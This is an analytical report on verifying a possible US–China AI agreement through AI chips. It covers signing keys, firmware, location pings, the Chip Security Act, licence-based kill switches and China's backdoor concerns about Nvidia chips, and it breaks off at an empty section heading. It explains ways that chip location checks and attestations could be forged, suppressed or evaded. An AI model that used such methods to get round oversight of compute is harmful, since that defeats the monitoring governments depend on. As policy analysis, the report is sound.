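# Who would control the equipment that verifies a US–China AI agreement

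## What the checks would rely on, and who makes it

Verification is how each party to an international agreement finds out whether the others are keeping to it. For an AI agreement between the United States and China, most proposals would place the checks in or around AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. American firms design the leading chips, and companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea manufacture them or supply the necessary machinery and memory. This raises the question of whether China could accept checks that run on equipment the United States controls, and whether the United States could accept checks that run on equipment from China.

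In arms control, the prover is the party whose compliance is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Here, the prover owns or operates the computers. In a mutual agreement, each state is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. A supplier state has legal or practical power over the firms that design or make the equipment, and may be the prover, the verifier or neither.

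### Where the talks stand

So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed on its form during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council published an almost identical passage with "AI" in place of "SI". Both passages appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither mentions verification, inspection or monitoring equipment. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,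 pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese state news agency's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited for republication by Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for coordination on AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account mentions no military understanding and no means of checking one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government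 has explained how the understanding would work.

None of these public texts contains verification terms, and a verified AI agreement between the two countries is still hypothetical. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would rather it stayed that way for now. They want the dialogue to be an exchange of technical practice in which neither side gives anything up in return for the other's restraint. They were answering, among others, the former US official Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that would put some limits on AI development in both countries. Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, expects the process to last at least a year or two and predicts that it will not produce a single arms-control treaty, because in both capitals the officials with authority are not the ones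 who can test advanced models.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September for systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that request alongside Trump's statement to the General Assembly, made the same week, that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned the Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying countries technology. A state that buys its chips from a rival has the same worry about any check that could also be used as a restriction.

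An incident channel avoids much of the difficulty over who makes the equipment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that such a channel does not require the two sides to trust each other strategically first. Each government would decide for itself what to report. Verification equipment, however, is useful only if it reveals what the side being checked would prefer to hide, so both sides have to care about how it works and who built it.

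### Why the checks end up in hardware

States can learn something about each other's AI programmes without cooperation. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, and spies may find out more. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (July 2025), explains that this is not enough for most rules on AI, because the same chips can run a weather model or carry out a forbidden training run, and the two look alike from outside the building. The verifier therefore needs the prover's cooperation. Chips are the natural focus of that cooperation because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and watch, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

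An agreement might require developers to test a new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before they release it. The verifier would then have to know that the model in use is the one that passed the test, and that no untested model is running elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide every such problem into checks on declared uses of computing and a search for undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

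Whistleblowers and interviews need hardly any new equipment, which makes them attractive where neither side trusts the other's hardware. But a government may employ only loyal people on the work it wants to hide. Features inside the chip would give the most exact account of a computation, but would also require the most reliance on the supplier. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect agreements on AI-enabled weapons, the subject of the Shenzhen understanding, to be verifiable only to a limited extent even after those five years.

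### Keys, signatures, firmware and commitments

Suppose a chip in a Chinese data centre reports to an American verifier that it ran a certain program. The verifier needs to know that the report came from that chip and that nobody altered it. The usual method uses a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The chip keeps the private key inside its circuitry, and anybody may know the public key. The chip uses the private key and the report to compute a short string, called a digital signature. The verifier then uses the public key to check that the signature matches the report. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has such a private key built in, though Harack and colleagues add that serious questions remain about how well on-chip keys withstand attack.

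A valid signature proves that the signer holds the key, but the verifier still has to trust that the key exists only in the chip. Under one common standard, the maker often writes a unique secret into each chip after manufacture. A maker that kept a copy could sign as that chip from anywhere. Everything built on the key depends on the same trust, including remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is and what software it is running.

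Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its internal controllers. Makers update it after sale to fix faults, and a chip with secure boot will run only firmware signed with an approved key, normally the maker's. This helps protect the chip against thieves and hackers, but it also means that the maker, or a state able to compel the maker, could issue an update that changes what the chip reports, and the chip would accept it as genuine. The owner could refuse the update but would then miss the fixes, and a verifier might well insist on the current version.

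A cryptographic commitment lets a prover keep data secret for now and show later that nobody has changed it. The prover runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and gives the verifier the code. In a standard form the commitment is c = H(r, d), where d is the data, H is the hash function and r is a random number that stops the verifier from testing guesses at d. If the verifier later asks to see the data, the prover reveals d and r, and the verifier recomputes the code and compares it with the original. Changing even one character of d would produce a different code.

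Commitments let a verifier check a large body of records by seeing only a small part of it. A prover might commit to a million log entries and open only a few hundred, chosen by the verifier. If the prover falsified a fraction f of the entries, the chance that n random openings miss every false one is about (1 − f)ⁿ. With one entry in a hundred false and 300 opened, that chance is about 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the verifier can recognise a false entry, e.g., by running the computation again. A commitment only prevents later changes to a record. A chip that logged the wrong program would still yield a valid commitment to a false log, so although the mathematics is very reliable, the verifier still has to trust the machine that produced the record.

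### Who makes the equipment

A chip goes through several stages of production between its design and its use in a data centre, and the suppliers at each stage have a different kind of control over it.

| Stage | Main suppliers | States with legal power | What the position allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and other American firms; Huawei in China | United States; China over Huawei | Writing firmware, holding the keys that approve it |
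| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; United States through export rules | Altering circuits, refusing orders |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands; United States through export rules | Withholding machines |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States | Withholding parts |
| Cloud | American and Chinese firms, operators in third countries | The operator's home state and the host state | Physical custody, cutting off customers |

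Two of these stages are close to monopolies. Harack and colleagues describe the Dutch firm ASML as the only provider of the lithography machines that print the circuits of cutting-edge chips, and TSMC of Taiwan as dominant in making the chips. By the count they cite, Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, and sales have grown substantially since.

The US government's power extends beyond American firms, because its export rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology or containing American chips. The Commerce Department used this power again in November 2026, when it moved to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The government can also act fast. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and three days later received an export control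 order restricting foreign access, so the company withdrew the model from the public entirely. The government has since lifted the restriction. The order concerned software, but a Chinese official could take it as a sign that Washington could also make an American chip firm change its firmware.

China's position is harder to measure. Huawei and others design AI chips there, and Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the firms that have built or announced confidential computing, a way of running a program so that the machine's operator cannot read it. In remarks carried by AsiaOne in November, Bessent said that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He also said that the best American chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese buyers have placed few orders for it. He was defending the administration's chip controls at the time. The few orders are also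 weak evidence about Chinese manufacturing, because Beijing has been in a dispute with Nvidia over security and has its own reasons to discourage purchases from the company.

A government can have legal power over a supplier without having power over a check. The Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping a machine, which would limit how many chips a foundry can make. But the machine prints whatever pattern the foundry loads into it, and it gives ASML no access to a chip sold years later. A chip designer that holds the firmware keys has much less power over the world's chip supply but far more over what an individual chip reports. The designer and the foundry therefore matter most for verification, while the bottlenecks further up the supply chain can help states count how many chips exist and trace where they went.

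### What control of the equipment allows

Privileged access is any power over the equipment that one party has and the other lacks. It may be written into the agreement or kept secret, and secret access is usually called a backdoor. Controlling the equipment could give a state four such powers.

A device that checks AI work could be misused to read sensitive data, because it sits close to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, and perhaps military or intelligence work. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage unless both sides vet them and limit how much they can transmit.

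Another check is to locate chips. A chip that answers signed messages from known servers reveals roughly how far away it is, and a military user may need to keep even that secret. Harack and colleagues suggest less precise measurements, or rules under which a state takes public responsibility for a chip without disclosing exactly where it is.

Whoever controls the equipment may also be able to disable chips. Under a licensing scheme, a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid, signed licence, so whoever issues the licences can restrict the chip by letting them lapse. Some Intel processors already have features that depend on a licence. The verifier need not be the issuer. Baker and colleagues outline a variant in which designated chips belonging to the prover approve the licences while the verifier watches the traffic, so the verifier can see what is running but cannot veto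 it. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The remaining power is to forge or suppress evidence. A state that had a copy of a chip's private key, or could choose the chip's firmware, could produce a signed report of something that never happened or stop a true report from being sent. Suppression is easier to explain away because AI chips often break down, and Harack and colleagues caution that a chip that stops responding is not a reliable sign of tampering.

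Reading, locating and disabling threaten the prover, because its data, chips and computing capacity are at stake. Forgery and suppression threaten whichever side lacks control of the equipment, whether it is the prover or the verifier. If a data centre in China is filled with Nvidia chips, the United States is both verifier and supplier state. It might hold all four powers, and it could forge a report to make China look like a violator. Under the American half of the same agreement, China checks a data centre in Texas that uses the same chips. American spying on that site would not concern China, but Washington could have the chips sign clean reports during a forbidden training run. One supplier state's control over the equipment would therefore leave China exposed as both prover and verifier.

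If China moved its data centres to Huawei chips, it would largely stop fearing American espionage and shutdown, but the United States would then have to trust reports signed with keys that a Chinese firm had installed. China's effort to build its own chips would therefore make the American half of the opening question more pressing.

### Why inspection cannot clear a finished chip

The distrustful side cannot check a modern AI chip simply by opening the equipment and looking. The chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no technique that can image them without destroying the chip. The destructive method is to photograph one layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off, and repeat for each layer below. They are not sure that even this would recover the whole design.

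A clean result on a destroyed chip also doesn't prove that the others are clean, since there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. How much this matters depends on how many chips the cheat needs to alter. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 chips and takes 100 apart, and the examiners would recognise any alteration they saw. If the scheme needs 5 per cent of the chips to be altered, the formula for sampled records gives about a 0.6 per cent chance of missing them all. If one altered chip is enough, for example because it sits among others that trust it and can read their unencrypted data, the chance of finding it is one in a hundred. An intelligence service with access to a factory would presumably choose a scheme that needs only one altered chip.

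Ordinary mistakes add to the difficulty, because an undiscovered flaw gives privileged access to whoever finds it first. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for protecting root keys. Makers can often repair firmware, but they usually cannot repair circuitry after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

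Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful than Harack and colleagues about untrusted supply chains. They think that extensive disclosure of chip designs, combined with scans to check that the hardware matches them, might make up for the lack of trust, but they list the matching step among the unsolved research problems. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets that give Nvidia and TSMC part of their lead, and their governments would treat a Chinese inspector on the production line as an economic and perhaps a military risk.

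Examiners can reliably image older, simpler chips that have a single layer and much larger features than current AI chips, so both sides could check them directly. These chips would be too slow to train a large model, but a device that only copies or checks another machine's traffic may need much less speed.

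## Location checks on exported chips and the Chip Security Act

Of the checks described so far, locating chips is the closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require checks on whether smugglers have diverted exported AI chips to China or another barred country. The bill would help enforce American export controls and is not part of any international agreement. But proposals for a US–China agreement rely on the same technique, and under the bill, American companies and officials would run it, so the bill shows fairly concretely what a supplier state could do with a check it controls.

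### How a ping measures distance

Location verification usually uses a ping, a timed exchange of messages between a chip and a server whose position the verifier knows. The server generates a long random number, called a challenge, records the time and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number and returns the signature. The server records the time again and checks that the signature matches the challenge. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot collect signatures in advance and store them on a machine near the server.

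Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the distance. If the round trip takes time T and the signal moves at speed v, the chip is at most d = vT/2 away. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the server. If the signal travels only through glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, the limit falls to about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, since an owner trying to cheat could send the messages part of the way by radio.

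Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the limit, including the time routers take to forward a message and the time the chip takes to sign it. If a chip in the next room needed 5 milliseconds to sign, the verifier could establish only that it was within about 750 km. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but would then depend on the maker's figure for it.

How fast a chip must answer a location check depends on where the server checking it is. The nearest Chinese province to Singapore is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the mainland. Hanoi is only about 135 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer in under 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of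 such checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond.

### What a ping cannot show

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. A verifier who treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest operators.

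A ping shows where the private key is, which may not be where the chip is. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could put it in a small device near the server and ship the chip anywhere. A maker that had kept a copy of the key could set up the same kind of device without touching the chip.

The answer also doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia replies in the same way whether its user is a local bank or a Chinese AI laboratory renting it over the internet. The Commerce Department addressed that gap separately with a rule in November (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A smuggled chip that is never connected to an outside network will not answer at all. Since legitimately held chips also fail, a missing answer can at most justify a visit.

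### What the bill would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025. The version his office published, *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required that, within 180 days of enactment, every covered chip have a mechanism to verify its location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". On 28 June, Huizenga filed a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for debate in the House.

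The June text of the bill lists inspections, company attestations and pings, and also allows any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. News reports describe the bill as a choice between the first three, as in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The attestation option is also narrower than the reports suggest. The company making the statement must have its headquarters in the United States, belong to a company that does, or have Commerce's approval as reliable. The text also calls for continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce would choose among the options, and could choose differently for different regions and companies. For example, it might require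 pings from a new firm in Malaysia but only a periodic statement from an American cloud company in Norway. It could also decide not to require pings from anyone.

Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the available mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. It would then study stronger mechanisms, report on them by two years after enactment, and have up to two more years to require them. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, calculates that improved checks might arrive four years after the law. Rehman also points out that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator who knew the date of an audit could move chips in or out beforehand.

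The wording became weaker again between March and June. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to make companies report chips that failed a check. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may" require this but doesn't have to. The March text also required the checks to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires only that they be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations.

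The June text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. This should give a Chinese buyer worried about foreign control little reassurance, because the clause does not forbid a kill switch and leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The later study must also cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which goes beyond locating them.

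The power most useful to an intelligence service is an administrative one that would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or transferring the chip.

### Where the bill stands

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The plan dates from the summer, when Beijing denounced it, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions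 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

On 3 December, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), from the American radio programme Marketplace, reported that Congress was still considering location trackers along with other chip controls. Later that day Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that his was the last approval the plan needed. Leaders expected to release the combined text within days, after which both chambers would have to pass it and the president sign it. Negotiators may have changed the June wording. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's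 Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If both that bill and the Chip Security Act pass, the newest chips under American location checks would mostly be in third countries.

### Whether chip makers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's report of the interview. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster's account is fairly specific, but he is recalling a private conversation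 and wants the bill to pass.

Nvidia's own actions since then are better evidence. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software against smuggling. The software uses server performance data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 processors, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export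 compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

That shows a company can collect such data from many chips at once, but it doesn't show whether the checks would work against owners who try to defeat them. The 100,000 processors equal less than 3 per cent of the data-centre processors Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, and presumably belong mostly to customers with no reason to evade the checks. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. The trade association may have been thinking of the harder task of checking chips whose owners resist, in which case it and Foster could both be right.

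The most serious technical objection is that a tracking mechanism gives attackers a new way in. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and kept a means of accessing. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a design flaw let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. The Center instead presents the flaw as one that let outsiders use the government's access. Clipper is therefore better evidence that determined owners would get around location checks than that spies would exploit them. Only one commercial phone used the chip, which also suggests that buyers may avoid equipment to which a government holds a key.

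### Who would hold the keys and see the results

The June text mentions a "trusted landmark server" but does not specify who has to trust it or who would run it. Chip makers or their contractors would probably run it. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that under the committee's version Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could write rules and process licences, but could hardly run a worldwide network of timing servers as well.

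For its own chips, Nvidia would then install the signing keys, write the firmware that answers the pings and perhaps operate the servers. The data-centre operator might see its own results. Commerce could demand them, though the bill offers some flexibility to countries whose laws restrict data exports. No foreign government would have a right to see anything. The table shows what this would mean for each kind of check and includes two designs that the bill does not call for.

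| Design | Who would run it | Who would learn the result | Powers it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Inspectors at the data centre | Exporter and Commerce | Locating; reading, if inspectors can connect to the machines |
| Attestation by an operator | An American or approved company | Commerce | Locating; false reports |
| Ping | Chip maker or server operator | Server operator, and Commerce on demand | Locating; forging or suppressing results |
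| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia and its customers | Customers and Nvidia, and US auditors | Locating; forging or suppressing results; some reading of how chips are used |
| Offline licence | Whoever signs the licences | Nobody, unless the issuer asks for a report | Disabling |
| Remote disablement | Whoever holds the command key | The issuer, if the chip confirms | Disabling |

A ping on its own gives no access to model weights or data. Fleet Intelligence could reveal more, because performance data shows how hard chips are working and so might show when a large training run begins. A less obvious risk is that the company timing a ping could forge the result. If it added 20 milliseconds to the recorded delay, chips in a lawful data centre in Vietnam would seem to have been moved to China. The operator would have only its own logs to dispute the result.

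A supplier can also punish an operator without a kill switch in the chip. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a report that Nvidia required cloud providers there to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. The threat of losing that status may influence an operator that depends on one supplier for new chips and repairs almost as much as a kill switch would.

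### Licences and kill switches

Earlier proposals went further than the bill. In January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed putting a secure module in exported AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The module would run only approved firmware and could require the owner to renew an operating licence. In the same month, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described a version of this approach, called offline licensing, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

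Under offline licensing, the chip contains the licence issuer's public key. A licence is a signed message that identifies the chip and gives it an allowance, such as a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, runs, and deducts what it uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads another licence. The chip doesn't have to report its location, and it needs no network connection because the owner can load the licence from a memory stick.

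With remote disablement, by contrast, the chip runs until it receives a signed command to stop. An owner can defeat this by disconnecting the chip from outside networks, as a military data centre would probably do anyway. Disconnecting the chip does not stop a licence from expiring. If licences last 90 days and fall due on different dates, half of a country's chips stop within 45 days of the issuer ending renewals, and the rest within 90. A longer licence gives the owner more time to react and the issuer less leverage.

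An issuer could also combine pings with licences by renewing licences only for chips that have answered a ping in time. Chips would then have to pass a location check to keep operating, which would give the issuer a way to disable them. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced chips, and someone would have to verify a chip's licence before it could connect. Chinese officials could reasonably ask how long the Chip Security Act's promise about kill switches will last.

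### How much a location gives away

Supporters of location checks argue that they are a mild measure. A ping reveals a chip's identity and approximate distance, but nothing about the work it is doing. In return, the United States could relax controls on countries it now distrusts mainly because their chips might end up in China. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's files raised the prospect of more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries, and the June text asks Commerce to recommend such changes. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", as quoted by Faisal. An error of 20 miles hardly matters for that purpose, except near a border.

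This argument is reasonable for a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf, although the Congressional Budget Office expects the act to increase licence refusals by Commerce. It is weaker for a state that regards the United States as a military rival. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, but it may contain only one or two large data centres, which satellites can photograph. The pings would then show how many chips each site holds, when more arrive and when they stop responding. If one of the sites does military work, that information could be used to target it. Commerce's records would be more exact than any ping, since audits and attestations would supply addresses and the names of users.

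China could ask for an exemption for military sites, though collecting less precise location data is more promising. An exempt site is the best place to hide a forbidden training run, and the United States would ask for the same exemption.

### What a mutual agreement would need instead

Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep its record of chips because the record could help to verify a treaty later. The record would help the American side by showing where American-made chips in China and elsewhere had gone, as long as their owners kept them connected, but it would show China nothing about the United States. The June text requires checks only on chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country, not on chips in the United States, where most of the computing that China would want to check takes place. Commerce could hardly compel Huawei to build an American mechanism into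 chips that it makes and sells inside China, either. A mutual agreement would have to cover the chips in both countries, whoever made them, and would need a count of them all, since a ping cannot find a chip that nobody has registered.

Each state would also have to run its own landmark servers and time the answers with its own clocks, so that neither could invent a delay that the other had to accept. However, a server has to be close to a data centre to provide useful evidence of its location. Telling a declared hall from a hidden one 20 km away would require an answer within about a tenth of a millisecond, so an American server would have to stand in or next to a Chinese data centre, and a Chinese server in or next to an American one. The host could then interfere with the server. If Chinese engineers secretly moved the American server, every distance measured from it would be wrong. Both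 sides would have to seal and guard the server, and would want to know what else was inside it.

Even with shared servers, the United States could use a copy of a chip's key to answer China's pings from a machine in Texas while the real chip worked somewhere undeclared. To prevent this, each owner could generate new keys with both sides watching, but existing chips may not allow that, and both sides would still rely on the maker's circuitry to keep the new keys from leaking.

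The rule being checked determines how coarse the location data can be. For a limit on the number of chips in a country, a server might report only whether each chip answered within 2 milliseconds, which puts it within 300 km, and then delete the exact delay. This would reveal little about any one base. It would be useless for a rule about a particular building, because the verifier would need to know that the chips are there and not in the next town. An agreement that depends more on declared sites therefore requires each side to give up more location data.

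The parties would also have to limit how each may use the results. The Chip Security Act uses chip locations to enforce export controls, and any violation of it counts as a violation of American export control law. China would presumably want a promise that Washington would not use treaty data to refuse licences, impose sanctions on companies or choose military targets. Breaches of such a promise would be hard to detect, because an official could act on a list of sites without mentioning it. It is therefore safer if the equipment never records the data than if a government promises not to use it.

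## China's response to Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

China objected to American location checks long before Congress was close to requiring them. On 31 July 2025, less than three months after Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. That dispute and another in 2026 over the more powerful H200 are the best available evidence of how China responds when the United States offers it useful AI hardware that Washington might be able to control.

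### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 in late 2023 as a weaker chip that American export rules then allowed it to sell to China. 德正 (2025), writing for the German broadcaster DW, reported that the H20 had 15 to 30 per cent of the H100's performance and made up 80 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in China. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. About two weeks later, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

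The Cyberspace Administration of China asked Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's alleged security risks and submit supporting documents, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its notice, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator wrote that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It named neither a bill nor the experts. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) took the remark about lawmakers to mean the Chip Security Act.

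Neither ground is evidence of a backdoor. Lawmakers' desire to require tracking in chips suggests, if anything, that the chips lack it. Nvidia could also have mature technology for remote shutdown without putting it in the H20. The regulator published no code, test result or description of a fault, and no proof of a backdoor in the H20 or its successor appears to have become public since.

The regulator had some reason to ask. A week earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that recommended using "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern. A Chinese official could read "existing" as an admission that some chips already had these features. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and operate them with special signals. It suggested that people in key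 confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely fines for a company at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to Nvidia. The regulator opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and ruled less than two months later that the company had failed. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other companies became wary of buying them. The summons did not begin a review of Nvidia, but Chinese customers knew about the Micron case and could see that a similar review and restrictions might follow.

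### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Tang reported. In August Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, said China had asked about backdoors and Nvidia had made it very clear that the H20 had none.

Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers would eventually find any hidden control, and that hospitals, air-traffic radar and other essential systems use the same processors. Like the opponents of the Chip Security Act, Nvidia cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia supports monitoring software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent", which it distinguishes from backdoors and kill switches.

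Nvidia's denial that its chips contain backdoors is plausible, because the company would lose customers everywhere if somebody found one, and many engineers would have to keep it secret. But a Chinese official would notice that the denial only describes the chips as they are now, and Nvidia cannot promise that Washington will never order a change. The denial also doesn't cover signed firmware updates, which the owner installs knowingly but cannot fully inspect.

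The foreign cloud companies that Nvidia will require to run Fleet Intelligence will know about the monitoring, but they may depend on Nvidia too much to withhold consent. The requirement doesn't contradict the blog post, since the software is not hidden in the chip, but it makes the regulator's claim about tracking look more plausible than it did in 2025. No comparable evidence has emerged for the claim about remote shutdown.

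### What happened to H20 purchases

In the week of the summons, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC because its stock could not meet demand in China, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

The Chinese government then discouraged firms from buying the H20, without announcing a ban. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest against using H20s for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The article relies on unnamed sources, but the pattern makes sense, because a backdoor would do much more harm on a computer that handles state secrets than in a data centre that recommends videos.

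### The H200 and the detour through the United States

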